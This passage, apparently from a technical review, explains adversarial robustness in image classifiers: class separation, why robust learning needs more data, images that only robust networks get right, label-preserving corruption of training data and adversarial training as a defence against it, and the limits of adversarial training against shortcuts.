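| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the budget, and the distances from test images to training images of other classes are even larger. *OCCAM* (2024) found that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are also typically well separated.

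Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations smaller than $r$. Their classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearest possible image. A clean image is at distance zero from its own class, so it is classified correctly. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays the same.

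In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, those distances would provide robust features that predict the label perfectly. But computing them requires knowing every possible image of every class, and a training set contains only some of these. A new photograph of a frog may be closer to a training image of a truck than to any training image of a frog.

The measurement also doesn't show that images in the same class share a robust pattern. Suppose we replaced the CIFAR-10 training set with 50,000 images of random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and labeled them at random. The images would almost certainly all be more than 0.9 apart, a much wider separation than in the real data. A robust classifier for those 50,000 images would exist, but it would be useless on new ones. Yang and colleagues accept that separation in a finite dataset doesn't guarantee a perfect classifier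 for the whole distribution, though they think close pairs are rare enough not to matter on standard test sets.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network also learned a rule that was robust on nearly all its training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.51% on the test images. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.84% on the training images and 83.51% on the test images, compared with 93.81% test accuracy for standard training.

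Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped some methods. It raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that weighs clean accuracy against stable predictions, from 48.58% to 52.32% on CIFAR-10 and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robustness.

On MNIST, robust training did not lower clean accuracy. The larger of two networks reached 99.59% clean accuracy with TRADES and 99.51% with standard training, and the TRADES network kept 98.73% accuracy under attack. So the drop in clean accuracy from robust training depends on the data, and on CIFAR-10 a large part of it looks like a failure to generalise.

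### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, give a simple case in which a good robust classifier exists but takes many more examples to learn. Each input has $d$ values and comes from

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the unknown vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries typically have size about 1. The noise $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner averages $y_i x_i$ over its $n$ training examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

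One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. This learner needs about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a constant, for 99% robust accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, unless the budget is very small. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better. When the noise is near its upper limit, any learning algorithm with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples has a robust error of nearly one half, about the same as always giving the same answer.

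The gap arises because each learned weight is the true value plus an error of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On a clean input, the errors push the score in different directions and mostly cancel. An adversary can make them all push the same way, by moving every input value according to the sign of its weight. When the errors dominate the weights, this lowers the score by about

$$0.8\,\varepsilon\, d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

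while the average score in favour of the true label is only $d$. The learner therefore needs $n$ to be larger than about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ can grow like $\sqrt{d}$, so can the number of examples.

Suppose $d = 3072$, every entry of $\theta^*$ is $1$ or $-1$, $\sigma = 4$, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A classifier trained on one example is right on about 99.9% of clean inputs but only about 2% of attacked ones. Training on four examples raises its robust accuracy to about 74%, and training on ten raises it above 99%.

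The learner here is trained in the standard way, without seeing any attacks, and more data alone makes it robust. More data would not help in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The fragility here comes from errors in the weights, and those errors carry no information about new inputs. This is close to the overfitting explanation, which the results on the relabelled sets are evidence against, but both kinds of fragility could occur in the same network.

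A second model explains why MNIST might be easier. Its input values are all $1$ or $-1$, and each matches the class label slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every value back to $1$ or $-1$ removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no more data than standard learning does. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding suits them in a way it doesn't suit colour photographs. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed to be robust on MNIST.

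On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network reached 47% robust accuracy on test images, which was the best published result at the time but about 50 points below its robust accuracy on the training images. In 2023, two entries on RobustBench reached about 71% at a budget of 8/255, with clean accuracy of about 93%. Both were trained on the original images plus 50 million generated ones, a thousand for every real image. The networks were also large and used newer methods, so the extra images don't account for the whole gain.

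If the generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, the generated images contain no information that wasn't already in the 50,000 photographs. The gain from adding them would then mean that earlier adversarial training had failed to extract robust features present in those photographs. That would be evidence against attributing the whole drop in clean accuracy to the loss of useful patterns.

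It is less clear that more data makes networks robust under *standard* training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on datasets ranging from ordinary ImageNet to collections of a billion images or more. The models' sensitivity to random changes in colour, contrast and brightness showed no consistent trend with dataset size. This is only weak evidence about adversarial robustness, because the models also differed in architecture and random changes are much milder than attacks.

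### When non-robust features mislead without an attack

Giving up non-robust features makes a network worse on some ordinary images and better on others, and the drop in clean accuracy is the net result. *Natural Jammers*, by Zhang and colleagues, studies the images on which the network does better. Its "jammed set" consists of the 2,140 images, out of 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set, that only the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly. Only the standard network was right on another 5,002, and the difference between the two counts accounts for the standard network's lead of nearly six points.

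The set exists for other networks too. When 17 adversarially trained networks were each compared with a standard network of the same architecture, the set contained 1,569 to 2,639 images, or 3.1% to 5.3% of the total. For the ResNet-50, raising the $\ell_2$ budget in training from 0.5 to 3 reduced the set from 2,317 images to 1,807, but increased the number of images that only the standard network got right from 3,803 to 8,463.

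The proposed mechanism, "spectral-spatial locking", is that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of its own image. That would explain why removing the detail corrected about a third of the mistakes, while transplanting it into other images almost never reproduced them. Which images belong to the jammed set also depends on position and on the networks. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing the image removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the set and added 873 new ones, and sets from different architectures had little overlap.

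A simpler explanation could account for much of this. By definition, the standard network gets every image in the jammed set wrong, so any change to its answers can only raise its accuracy there. If many of these images lie close to a decision boundary, a slight crop or blur will correct the network's answers on some of them, while causing errors on other images it previously got right. The standard network's average confidence was 0.52 on the jammed set and 0.66 on the images that it alone got right, which fits this explanation.

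A second standard network, trained from a different random start, would serve as a control. Two such networks ordinarily disagree on some images, and only disagreement beyond that level would be due to non-robust features. Applying the same crops and filters to images that one standard network gets right and the other gets wrong would show whether the recovery is specific to the jammed set.

Even so, the two networks make different mistakes. At least one of them was right on 80.4% of the images, compared with 76.15% for the standard network alone. No method can always pick the right one, but combining them can help. Of the robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compares at 8/255, the one with the highest clean accuracy (about 95.2%) combines a robust classifier with a standard one.

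### Corrupted training data

The relabelled sets also imply that someone who can make imperceptible changes to training images can ruin a classifier without changing any labels. Nakkiran pointed out that this follows just from renaming the classes. In the shifted-label set, a picture of a bird carries a faint pattern for "cat" and the label "cat", and a network trained on such pictures tends to recognise clean cats. Renaming every label to the class before it gives the bird picture its correct label, "bird", but the network then learns to call clean cats "bird".

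Based on the figures from Ilyas and colleagues, such a network would give the wrong, shifted answer on 43.7% of clean test images. A person checking the training set would find nothing wrong, because all the labels match the pictures.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, tested adversarial training as a defence. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 training images in six different ways within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, kept the correct labels, and trained a ResNet-18 on each version. The table gives accuracy on clean test images:

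| Training method | Uncorrupted data | Most harmful corruption | Least harmful corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.62% | 9.40% | 61.35% |
| With random noise added | 94.26% | 10.52% | 63.36% |
| Adversarial | 85.18% | 82.84% | 86.74% |

With standard training, accuracy fell to chance in the worst case, while adversarially trained networks lost at most 2.3 points. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, so the defence depends on training against the worst perturbation rather than a typical one.

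There is a simple reason why it works. If the attacker has moved each image by at most $\varepsilon$, the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the corrupted version. Adversarial training with the same budget minimises the worst loss anywhere in that region, and this can't be lower than the loss on the original. In symbols, for a corrupted image $\hat{x}$ and its original $x$,

$$L(\theta, x, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, \hat{x}+\delta, y)$$

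The guarantee fails if the attacker's budget is larger than the defender's. It also covers only the loss, so it helps little when the network can't make the right-hand side small. In practice, a training budget somewhat smaller than the attacker's often worked better. Against $\ell_2$ corruptions of size 0.5, Tao and colleagues got the best clean accuracy with training budgets between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the corruption.

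As usual, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, by 9.4 points on uncorrupted data, which is a large loss for protection against an attack that may never come. Tao and colleagues found that adding clean images to the training set also helped on SVHN, and this works with standard training as well.

One of the six corruptions used no source network. It added the same faint random pattern to every image in a class, and accuracy under standard training still fell to 10.12%. Because the pattern is unrelated to real photographs, the network can't have been misled by a useful feature of the original data. It seems to have learned a very simple signal and ignored the objects in the images, as the work on ease of learning would predict. Training data can therefore be vulnerable to corruption even when it contains no useful non-robust features.

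### Robustness and shortcuts

Adversarial training removes a shortcut only if the perturbation budget is large enough to cover it. It can remove a faint artificial signal, but most shortcuts are far too large.

Tao and colleagues demonstrated this with the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues, on which standard networks use only the digit. The table shows accuracy after randomising the digits, so that 50% is chance and only the vehicles can help:

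| Network | Standard training | Adversarial, 0.3 everywhere | Adversarial, 1 on the digit and 0 on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.1% | 51.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 48.8% | 49.2% | 90.8% |

A budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but it is too small to turn a 0 into a 1. It is large enough to badly damage the photograph of the vehicle, which makes the vehicle even less useful to the network. With the last budget, the adversary can replace the digit completely but can't alter the vehicle, and the networks learn to use the vehicle instead.

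That success depends on knowing what the shortcut is and where to find it. A researcher with that knowledge could cover up the digits instead. The new rule also reduced accuracy on the ordinary test images from about 100% to about 90%, because the digit had predicted the class perfectly in those images.

Adversarial training can even make a model rely more on a shortcut. This should happen in the linear example of Puli and colleagues, where the shortcut is more robust than the reliable feature.

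Adversarial training helps when the shortcut consists of faint detail, as it did on the corrupted tissue images of Mouton and colleagues. But it hurt performance on images with simulated fog. Whether it helps under new conditions therefore depends on whether those conditions disturb the same features as the attack used in training.
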